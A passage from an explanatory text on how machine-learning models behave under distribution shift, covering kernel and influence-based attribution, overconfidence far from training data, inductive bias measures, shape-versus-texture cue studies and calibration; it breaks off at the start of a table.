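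For a given kernel, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie, so concept shift doesn't change it. If the relation between x and y changed after training, the variance at x = 2 would still be 0.22 for ℓ = 4.

### Similarity in a network's gradients

Distance between pixel values is a poor guide to which X-rays are alike. Moving a picture a few pixels sideways changes most of its pixel values but not the diagnosis. A trained network may use a better notion of similarity, and one way to recover it is through gradients. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the network's output for x would change with a small change in each weight. The neural tangent kernel is the dot product of two such lists:

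K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Training on x′ moves the weights a small step along ∇f(x′), in the direction that reduces the error. To a first approximation, this changes the output for x in proportion to K(x, x′), so the kernel measures how much training on one example affects the prediction for another.

For a straight line f(x) = wx + b, the gradient is (x, 1) and the kernel is xx′ + 1. A training point at x′ = 1 has a kernel value of 3 at x = 2 and 11 at x = 10, so its effect on the prediction grows with distance. A straight line has no length scale beyond which its predictions stop depending on the training data, so the lung-capacity line still gives a value at age 90.

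The tangent kernel describes a network at one setting of its weights. In the theoretical limit of infinitely wide networks it stays the same throughout training, but in real networks it changes. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proposed adding it up over the whole of training. His path kernel is

K_path(x, x′) = ∫ ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) dt,

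where the integral follows the weights from their starting values to their final ones. He proved that, as the training steps become infinitely small, the trained network's output approaches

f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K_path(x, xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training cases, b is the output before training, and aᵢ reflects how strongly the error on case i pushed the weights.

Two inputs can be far apart even when the model's gradients with respect to its parameters are similar at both. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, f(x) = a sin(cx + d). Its gradient with respect to a, c and d is (1, 0, 0) at every maximum, however far apart the maxima are, so a model of this form carries what it learns at one maximum over to all the others.

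Domingos's formula resembles a kernel machine, a method that predicts by comparing a new case with stored ones. But a kernel machine gives each stored case a fixed weight, whereas Domingos acknowledges that his weights aᵢ and offset b depend on the new case x. A high kernel value therefore does not by itself show that a training case contributed much to a prediction. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) leaves open whether the path kernel describes a broader class of models than kernel machines. Domingos's proof also leaves out the effect of finite training steps.

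*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems for classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. Within each training step, its method holds the gradients of the training cases fixed, as real training does, and lets the gradient of the new case vary continuously. The resulting kernel reproduced a small network's outputs to within machine precision. On images of handwritten digits, using a single gradient per step, as earlier work had done, matched the network poorly, while using 200 points per step matched it closely. The method needs the weights from every training step, which developers of large models rarely keep.

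The exact kernel behaved differently from the Gaussian one. On a toy problem with three clusters of points, its values were not proportional to the distance between inputs. When Bell and colleagues used it to estimate uncertainty, the estimated uncertainty decreased farther from the training data in most directions.

### Influence functions

Influence functions address a more practical question, namely how the loss (the model's error score) on a new case z′ would change if the training set had not contained case z. Retraining without z would answer it, but large models have far too many training cases for that. The usual approximation is

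I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the loss and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Dividing I by the number of training cases gives the estimated increase in the loss on z′ from removing z. Replacing H with the identity matrix leaves a dot product of loss gradients, which for a single output is the tangent kernel multiplied by two error terms. Influence therefore differs from similarity. A training case that the model already fits perfectly has no estimated influence, even on an identical new case.

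The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss where H is invertible. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption usually fails for neural networks, because developers rarely train them to convergence and their loss often has flat or downward-curving directions. Standard fixes make H invertible but change what the formula estimates.

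Influence functions also miss interactions between training cases. Suppose a model predicts the mean of five 0s and five 1s, which is 0.5. Removing one of the 1s lowers the mean by 0.056, close to the influence estimate of 0.05. Removing all five lowers it by 0.5, but the estimate is only 0.25, because it adds up five separate effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of retraining.

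### Do these measures predict what retraining does?

All three measures describe either one training path or a small neighbourhood of one set of weights, so they may not identify the data a prediction depends on. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MathaMAGICal* by removing data and retraining. They trained language models with 86 and 152 million parameters on web text and arithmetic problems, then used MAGIC, a method that traces the loss on a new case back through every training update, to predict the effect of removing blocks of training text.

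Over the full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation overflowed and left 44.7% of the scores without a finite value. Capping the numbers fixed the overflow, but the rank correlations between the predicted and actual effects of removing data were 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, not clearly above chance. Over windows of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. A simpler score, the dot product of loss gradients at one checkpoint, had correlations near zero on the same removals. This score is the tangent kernel weighted by error terms, so the result is evidence against using the tangent kernel at a single checkpoint to identify which data matter.

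The rankings also depended on the training run, and were almost unrelated (correlations between −0.01 and 0.09) when Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser. Patterns across kinds of data were much more stable. For instance, worked examples were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. With all the worked examples removed, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of text was removed at random. However, the worked examples had the same format as the test, which may be part of why the model depended on them. Most of the windows also come from a single training run.

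A single retraining is a noisy standard too, because even two runs on the same data differ. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check that trains GPT-2-small, an early language model, 2,550 times to average out this noise for just 50 removed examples.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether training examples with high influence scores are relevant to the prediction. To check that a model had learned a grammatical construction, such as "himself" referring back to "the boy", from the sentences containing it, they removed those sentences and trained a second model on the remaining data. They did the same for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact, and the kind of relevance varied with the setting.

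Researchers still disagree about what counts as similar for these measures. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues as evidence that influence reflects shared reasoning inside a model. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the same study to support the view that surface features of the text drive influence. Both could be true of different prompts, since problems that need the same reasoning often share wording too.

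On this evidence, a claim that a prediction relies on a particular training example holds for at most one training run. Claims about kinds of training data are better supported and more useful for judging distribution shift.

### Inputs far from all the training data

A Gaussian process with the kernel above returns to its starting guess far from the training data. Two well-known results seem to conflict on whether neural networks do the same.

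Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that many networks become more and more certain as an input is scaled up. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, t), and similar piecewise linear parts. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each class's score changes linearly with α, and the highest score's lead over the others grows without limit. With two classes and a lead of 0.5α, softmax, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, gives a confidence of 73% at α = 2 and 99.3% at α = 10.

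The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no two classes have scores with the same slopes in the final region. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. The theorem does not cover standard transformers, because they rescale their activations at each layer, and this rescaling is not piecewise linear.

Hein and colleagues also proved that a classifier built from Gaussian kernels becomes uncertain far from its training data, so the overconfidence is not inevitable. Suppose there are ten classes, and the kernel weights of any two classes differ by at most 100 in total. The classifier's confidence is then within one percentage point of 10%, which is a uniform guess, once the nearest training point is about 3.7 length scales away.

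Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs often drifted towards the best constant guess, the single output with the lowest average loss on the training data. For a classifier, this guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. The researchers tested image and text models on eight data sets with shifts such as blur, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by new users. They measured the size of each shift by how well a simple classifier could distinguish the new data from the training data.

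One explanation for why a network's predictions approach a constant on unusual inputs is that these inputs produce activations that align poorly with the network's weights. The activations then shrink from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output. In the trained networks examined, the constant terms alone gave roughly the best constant guess.

The evidence is weaker for text than for images. Kang and colleagues enlarged the shift in the reviews by keeping only those that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident about cases they get wrong, so this selection alone would move the average output towards the constant guess.

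The two results are compatible because they concern different ways of moving away from the data. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every class score by the same number. Suppose one of two classes leads by a score of 5 on a typical image, giving 99.3% confidence, and by 0.2 on a strange image of the same overall brightness, giving 55%. This drop is the kind of drift that Kang and colleagues observed. Multiplying the strange image by 25 brings the lead back to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%, consistent with the theorem. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis keeps inputs within a fixed length, so it doesn't cover the theorem's limit.

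Hein and colleagues measured both effects in the same networks. The noise images in the third column consist of smoothed random or shuffled pixels. The last column gives the typical factor by which they had to multiply unsmoothed random noise before the network was 99.9% confident.

| Training images | Confidence on ordinary test images | Confidence on noise images | Factor needed for 99.9% confidence |
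|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 |

Confidence was lower on noise for every network, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but it stayed far above the roughly 10% or 1% that a constant guess would give. Even when Hein and colleagues forced the multiplied noise back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of the images received a confidence above 95%. Training the networks to be uncertain about noise reduced this figure to between 0% and 50%, with little effect on accuracy, but large enough inputs still produced near-certain predictions.

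Predictions therefore tend to drift towards the constant guess, but not always. Kang and colleagues report that they did not do so for images that an attacker had altered to fool the network. Nor did they when the researchers added speckled noise to photographs used by a model to estimate people's ages. The estimates rose with the noise, and the researchers suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

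When predictions do drift towards a constant guess, they become cautious only if that guess is cautious. In one experiment, a model earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always choosing the same class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a model trained to predict rewards drifted towards abstaining on unfamiliar images. An ordinary classifier, which was not trained with the option to abstain, almost never abstained. The constant guess also fits the test data only if there is no label shift. If the Mount Sinai pneumonia network reverted completely to its constant guess, it would give every NIH X-ray a pneumonia probability of about 34%, although only 1.2% of them carry the label. Calibration has to be measured separately to find out whether confidence falls in step with accuracy.

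### How much shift a prediction can tolerate

In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) start from the model's probabilities instead of the input's position. Their method applies to generative classifiers, which learn a joint probability p(c, x) for every combination of class c and input x and predict the class with the highest value for a given input. They replace a share ε of the learned distribution with any other distribution and look for the smallest ε that could change the prediction.

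In the worst case, the replacement puts all its probability on the same input with the rival class. If Δ is the difference between p(c, x) for the predicted class and for the runner-up, the two classes tie when (1 − ε)Δ = ε, so the prediction tolerates a share of

ε = Δ / (1 + Δ).

Suppose a model with two classes assigns them joint probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 with one input. Its confidence is 75% and the tolerance is 3.8%. For a rarer input with joint probabilities of 0.006 and 0.0005, confidence rises to 92%, but the tolerance falls to 0.5%. A smaller change to the distribution could reverse the second prediction because the model assigns so little probability to that input.

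Rare inputs therefore have a low tolerance under this measure. But ε reflects how wrong the learned probabilities could be before the answer for a fixed input changed, and its formula does not compare that input with any training case, so it does not measure distance from the training data. Even the most common input in the training data has zero tolerance if its two classes have equal probabilities of 0.10. A Gaussian process that had seen many cases like it would have a small variance there, because the variance reflects how much nearby evidence the model has.

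To test the measure, Detavernier and De Bock trained naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class, on artificial data sets of 25, 50 or 100 cases. They ranked 1,000 test predictions by robustness and by several standard measures of uncertainty, then checked how accurate the top-ranked predictions were. With more shift or less data, the predictions ranked highest by robustness stayed more accurate than those ranked highest by the uncertainty measures. With 100 cases and no shift, the two approaches did about equally well. The test problems had only three classes and four features.

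A local version of robustness quantification perturbs the class frequencies and each feature's frequencies separately. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares several measures and reports that local versions were often the best overall, especially under distribution shift. It recommends combining them with measures of uncertainty. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) extends the local approach to a family of tree-based models. Applying it to image classifiers remains future work.

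The tolerance guarantees a prediction only against changes of up to ε, and real shifts can be far larger. Going from Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate to the NIH's, for example, would mean replacing at least 96% of the learned distribution, because keeping more than 4% would leave more pneumonia cases than the NIH's rate allows. ε can never exceed 50%, so it could not guarantee any prediction against that shift. The measure could still help decide which predictions a doctor at the new hospital should check first.

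## Which pattern a model carries over to new cases

Many patterns fit the same past cases. We may therefore know how much weight a model gives those cases, and how far from them it still relies on them, without knowing what it will predict. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman used an invented word to show that some of these patterns lead to contradictory predictions about the next case.

### Grue

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. If t is midnight tonight, every emerald examined so far is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but the first implies that an emerald dug up tomorrow will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

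An object is "grue" if it is green and first observed before tomorrow, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far has been grue, so someone who expects an emerald first observed tomorrow to be blue also expects the future to resemble the past. This illustrates Ratti's point that the principle yields no prediction until we specify in what respect the future resembles the past.

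Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" cover blue things examined before t and green things not examined before t. A thing is then green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. For a person who learned "grue" and "bleen" first, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have often used for such predictions in the past, which is a criterion based on the history of language rather than on facts about emeralds.

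The same problem arises with the pneumonia detector from Mount Sinai. Suppose rule A labels an X-ray positive whenever the lungs show signs of pneumonia, and rule B gives the same answer as rule A on every X-ray with Mount Sinai's metal token and the opposite answer on all others. The two rules agree on every Mount Sinai X-ray, including those set aside for testing, so no amount of data from that hospital can favour one over the other. We don't expect a network to learn rule B because of what we know about networks, rather than because of the data. But some deployed systems do learn less contrived rules of this kind, called shortcuts, which rely on cues that stop predicting the label after a shift.

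### The no-free-lunch theorem

The claim that no learner can do without an inductive bias rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. One exact version concerns a finite set of inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1, and training data that give the correct labels of some of them:

*Averaged with equal weight over all possible labellings of the inputs, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the inputs outside the training data.*

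To prove this, suppose ten inputs are unseen. Whatever the training labels are, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labellings agree with them, and each unseen input has label 0 in half of these and label 1 in the other half. Any prediction for that input is therefore right in exactly half of them. If an algorithm gets eight of the ten right under one labelling, it gets two right under the labelling that reverses all ten labels.

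The theorem does not imply that all algorithms do equally well on the tasks people meet in practice. It weights all labellings equally, which makes every unseen label an independent fair coin flip, as Carnap's rule does when λ is infinite. Most of these labellings have no pattern. For example, if the ten inputs lie in a row, only 20 of the 1,024 labellings change value at most once along it. For 100 inputs, only 200 out of about 10³⁰ do. Real tasks are not drawn at random from all possible labellings, and an algorithm that favours labellings with few changes can do well on many of them. The theorem also does not determine how strong a bias a given task needs.

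### Inductive bias in bits

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, proposed measuring this as an amount of information. They start from a very broad set of rules, keep those that fit the training data, and ask what share of these also reaches a target error e on the test distribution. The inductive bias that the task requires is

−log₂ (share of the fitting rules with a test error of at most e).

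If 1 rule in 1,024 reaches the target, the task requires 10 bits, and it requires one more bit each time the share of rules that reach the target halves. In the example with ten unseen inputs, one of the 1,024 labellings is right about all ten, so perfect accuracy requires 10 bits. Eleven labellings make at most one mistake, so allowing one mistake lowers the requirement to 6.5 bits. Allowing five mistakes lowers it to 0.7 bits.

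Real tasks have too many fitting rules to count, so the 2023 paper derived only an upper bound, using all functions that vary no faster than a fixed limit. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the bound was 3.43 × 10³² bits. It grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the inputs vary, and much more slowly with the amount of detail in each.

In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) replaced the bound with an estimate from samples. They sampled rules in two ways. First, they fitted a Gaussian process to the training data and drew 100,000 functions from it that approximately match the training labels and vary at random elsewhere. Second, they trained 100 networks of the same design, each with different starting weights and a different order of training examples.

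Almost none of the sampled rules reach the target error, so counting successes would not work. The researchers instead fitted a curve to the rules' test errors and used its lower tail to estimate how rare success is. They chose a scaled non-central chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squared normal variables whose means need not be zero. This choice is well justified for the Gaussian process because its predictions are normally distributed, so their squared errors add up to a variable of almost this kind. The table gives the resulting estimates in bits.

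| Task | Functions from the Gaussian process | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 29 | 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Matching a handwritten character to one of five examples (Omniglot) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The tasks rank in the same order in both columns. The lower figures for networks mean that choosing a network already supplies much of the bias these tasks need. This advantage is smallest for Omniglot, where a plain network has no built-in assumption that the new character should relate to its label as the five examples relate to theirs.

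The order of the figures is more certain than their sizes. A requirement of 327 bits means that fewer than one trained network in 10⁹⁸ would reach the target, and the researchers inferred this from 100 networks. The fitted curve can match all 100 errors and still be badly wrong so far out in the tail. The paper's error bound includes a term for this mismatch, but the term is zero only if the true distribution has the assumed form. The comparison with the Gaussian process may also overstate the networks' advantage. The kernel has a length scale of 1, and with pixel values between 0 and 1, two images are usually many length scales apart. As a result, most functions drawn from the process do little better than guessing on new images. A longer length scale might narrow the gap.

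The same method can measure the bias that a particular model provides, with the model's own test error as the target. On the SVHN house numbers, AlexNet, an early image network, provided 67.5 bits and the later DenseNet provided 507.1. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet provided 7.2 bits and the other five models provided zero, which means that random networks from the comparison set did at least as well as those five. The zeros are doubtful because the method needs squared error and published results give accuracy, so the researchers entered a model with 80% accuracy as having an error of 0.20. If the squared error is averaged over the ten outputs, as is usual, a model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has an error of only 0.09, so the 80% model would look worse than one that had learned nothing.

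### Bits on a shifted test set

The definition includes the test distribution, so the number of bits can change with the test data even if the training data and the set of rules stay the same. Boopathy and colleagues' 2023 analysis does not require the training and test distributions to match. Their upper bound contains the Wasserstein distance between the two, which is the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the simplified version of the bound, doubling this distance adds one bit for every dimension of the rule that the training data leave undetermined.

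Neither paper compares the requirement before and after a shift, but the definition could be used to do so. Suppose 1,024 rules fit the Mount Sinai data, 64 of them reach the target error on new Mount Sinai patients, and one reaches it on NIH patients. The requirement is then 4 bits at Mount Sinai and 10 bits at the NIH, and the difference of 6 bits would be the extra bias needed to reach the target error after the shift.

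This subtraction can mislead. If 64 rules reached the target at the NIH and 64 entirely different rules reached it at Mount Sinai, the difference would be zero, even though no rule worked at both hospitals. A safer measure is the share of rules passing the first test that also pass the second. In the original example, if the rule that works at the NIH also works at Mount Sinai, this share is 1 in 64, or 6 bits. If no rule passes both tests, the share is zero and the number of bits is infinite.

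The number of bits also doesn't show which rule a trained model follows. Rules A and B have the same error at Mount Sinai, so they would get the same number there. To find out which one the model follows, researchers need inputs on which the rules disagree.

### Setting two cues against each other

In photographs of cats, the outline of a cat and the texture of fur nearly always appear together, so a network could learn to recognise cats by either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) investigated which cue convolutional neural networks (CNNs) use. CNNs apply the same small filters across the whole image, and those in the study were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

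The researchers first removed texture by turning objects into black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these, but such pictures differ from photographs in many ways, so the missing texture may not be the reason. They therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as one with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. They built these images only from pictures that all four networks had classified correctly.

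Among answers that matched either an image's shape or its texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

Networks prefer texture partly because they can do well on ImageNet without learning shape. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on these pictures followed shape in 81% of the answers that matched either shape or texture, compared with 22% when trained on the original photographs. This shows that the preference for texture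 was not a fixed property of the architecture.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

For several years, many researchers accepted that CNNs trained on ImageNet rely on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that style transfer copies colour and pieces of outline along with the texture, and spreads all three across both object and background. Participants in the original study also answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories, which may have pushed them towards shape.

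Their more basic objection is that when cues conflict, a model can follow one because it is conspicuous, even if it does not need that cue to recognise ordinary pictures. They therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much of its accuracy each model kept. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the patches. They used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table shows the percentage of accuracy kept.

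| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance considerably. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

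The comparison between columns assumes that the manipulations were about equally severe, but there are signs that they were not. By the paper's own measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. The shuffle also reduced people's accuracy far more than the filter did.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that such percentages are not on a common scale. For example, moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape scores without making the object any harder to recognise. They instead measured how well a fixed set of simple image features separates the categories. Let J be the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. If a manipulation lowers J from 2.0 to 0.5, it has removed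 1 − 0.5/2.0, or 75%, of the separation. They then blurred pictures to reduce texture and warped them to distort shape, using settings that removed similar amounts of separation. All five CNNs kept less accuracy under blurring than under warping, which the researchers take as evidence that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

This does not show that the unequal severity explains the earlier result, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the manipulations, replacing shuffling with warping and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. In their first comparison, before they matched severity, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. An ordinary blur also damages edges more than the filter does, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may come from damage to shape.

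### Reliance depends on the intervention

In a fourth study, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the original cue-conflict images are hard to recognise by either cue. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels allowed, CNNs' predictions matched the shape category on only 4% of these images and the texture category on 21%. The researchers made new images with either a clear shape or a clear texture, and scored each model by how high it ranked the right label. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original images. The shapes and textures come from different categories, such as clocks and strawberries, so the score also depends on how easy each category is to recognise.

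| Study | Intervention | Result for ResNet-50 | Stronger cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Shape of one category, texture of another | 22% of matching answers follow shape | Texture |
| Burgert and colleagues | Shuffled patches or edge-preserving filter | Keeps 28% without local shape, 80% with reduced texture | Local shape |
| Jiang and colleagues | Warping or blurring | Keeps 72% when warped, 64% when blurred (before matching) | Texture |
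| Kim and colleagues | Each cue shown by itself | Texture preference of 0.49 | Neither |

The networks in the table have the same architecture but may have different weights, and the two versions of ResNet-50 that Burgert and colleagues tested show how much training can matter. Even with identical weights, the four results could all be correct, because the tests measure different things. A conflict test shows which cue a network follows when the two disagree. Suppression shows how much accuracy depends on one cue when the other is still available, and the result varies with how the experimenter removes the cue. A claim that ResNet-50 relies on texture is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the intervention used.

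The most informative intervention for a particular distribution shift is the one that most resembles it. If a new camera will produce blurrier pictures, blurring the test pictures is more useful than giving pictures of cats the texture of elephant skin.

### A model that uses both cues and switches

All of these tests can fail to distinguish a model that combines two cues from one that switches between them. Let s be the signal from shape and t the signal from texture. Each is 1 when it fully supports the correct category, −1 when it fully supports a wrong one, and 0 when an experimenter has removed it. A model answers correctly if its score is above zero. The first model combines the cues, with a score of 0.6s + 0.4t. The second uses only shape when shape is clear and only texture otherwise.

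| Input | Score of the blending model | Score of the switching model |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues intact | 1.0 | 1 |
| Texture of a wrong category | 0.2 | 1 |
| Shape removed | 0.4 | 1 |
| Texture removed | 0.6 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

Both models follow shape whenever shape and texture conflict. Removing just one cue doesn't lower either model's accuracy, which suggests that they rely on neither. Only removing both cues shows that the models need at least one. Showing each cue alone doesn't separate the models either, because both recognise shape and texture.

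Reporting the result as a ratio loses even more information. Kim and colleagues point out that a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They therefore also report a separate score for each cue, which showed that some training methods made ResNet-50 better at using both cues. But separate scores still don't show which cue the model will use when both are present.

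Burgert and colleagues found a hint of switching in real networks. They compared ResNet-50s trained from scratch on small image datasets with others pretrained on ImageNet. The networks trained from scratch lost more accuracy when image patches were lightly shuffled, but in several cases kept more under heavy shuffling, most clearly on a flower dataset. The researchers suggest that these networks relied more on texture or colour as shape deteriorated. However, a fixed blend that gives texture and colour enough weight could produce the same result, because those cues determine the prediction once the shape signal is weak.

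Varying both cues together would distinguish the two explanations. In the blending model, changing t from 1 to −1 lowers the score by 0.8 however clear the shape is. In the switching model, the same change has no effect while the shape is clear and lowers the score by 2 once it isn't. The experimenter has to record the score itself, because accuracy shows only whether it is above zero. The experimenter also has to test several degrees of damage to the shape to find where the switch happens. Suppose the model switches when edge contrast falls below 40% of normal. It would then use shape in every picture from a camera that gives 50% and texture in every picture from one that gives 30%, but tests with the first camera alone would not reveal this.

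## How accurate a model expects to be on new data

A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible label, and its confidence in an answer is the probability of the label it chose. Its average confidence over a set of cases is a forecast of its accuracy on them, and this forecast can be badly wrong on new data.

### Calibration and the confidence gap

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, define perfect calibration as

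P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be correct, and likewise for every other confidence level. If this holds on a set of data, the model's average confidence equals its accuracy there. The confidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

A model with a gap of zero can still be miscalibrated, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model has 95% confidence in half of its answers and 65% in the rest, and is right 80% of the time in both groups. Average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, but every confidence figure is off by 15 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) detects this. It is computed by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the absolute gap in each group, weighted by group size. In this example, the ECE is 15 points. Because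 the gaps are absolute, the ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

Calibration also depends on where the data come from. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, note that a classifier cannot in general be calibrated on two samples with different label frequencies. For example, if Mount Sinai and the NIH differed only in how common pneumonia was, the pneumonia detector could not be calibrated at both.

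### Reading the gap as an assumption

Developers often calibrate a trained network by temperature scaling, which divides all its class scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 4, the confidence in the higher-scoring class is 98%. A temperature of 2 halves the difference and lowers the confidence to 88%. Developers choose the temperature that best fits held-out labelled data from the training distribution, then leave it fixed.

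When the model later gives an answer about an X-ray from another hospital with 88% confidence, the only support for that figure is that about 88% of answers with that confidence were right on the old data. Using the figure at the new hospital assumes that accuracy will be the same there. If only 70% of those answers are right, the assumption was off by 18 percentage points.

This reading works only if the model was calibrated on familiar data, and many models are overconfident even there. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that instruction tuning harms calibration and that the six open models they tested were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers attributed to the user. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models on clean questions and on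 questions with buried evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, and this gap was stable across the two sets. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean questions and mildly overconfident on the others. Its gap was smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it is better evidence of a failed assumption because it grew when the data changed.

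A better measure of the assumption is therefore the change in the gap. Suppose a model has these results before and after a shift:

| | Old data | New data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 92% | 88% | −4 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 72% | −16 |
| Confidence gap | 4 | 16 | +12 |

The model's confidence fell only a quarter as much as its accuracy. This widened the gap between them from 4 points before the shift to 16 points on the new data.

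The gap between confidence and accuracy can also change because the new data have a different mix of easy and hard cases. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that language models are most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. Suppose a model has 85% confidence and 95% accuracy on easy questions, and 75% confidence and 65% accuracy on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the gap is zero. If 90% of the new questions are hard, the gap is 8 points, even though the model's confidence and accuracy on each kind are unchanged. The failed assumption is that the mix would stay the same. Using matched questions before and after the shift removes this effect.

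### Calibration under increasing shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift. It tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity each. It also tested text classifiers on newsgroups left out of training, and a model that predicts clicks on online ads with a growing share of its categorical inputs replaced by random values.

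Accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift increased for all the methods the researchers tried. The table gives the ECE in percentage points across the altered versions of each data set. Each ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points. Dropout averages many predictions from one network, with randomly chosen units switched off each time.

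| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Ad clicks: median | Ad clicks: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
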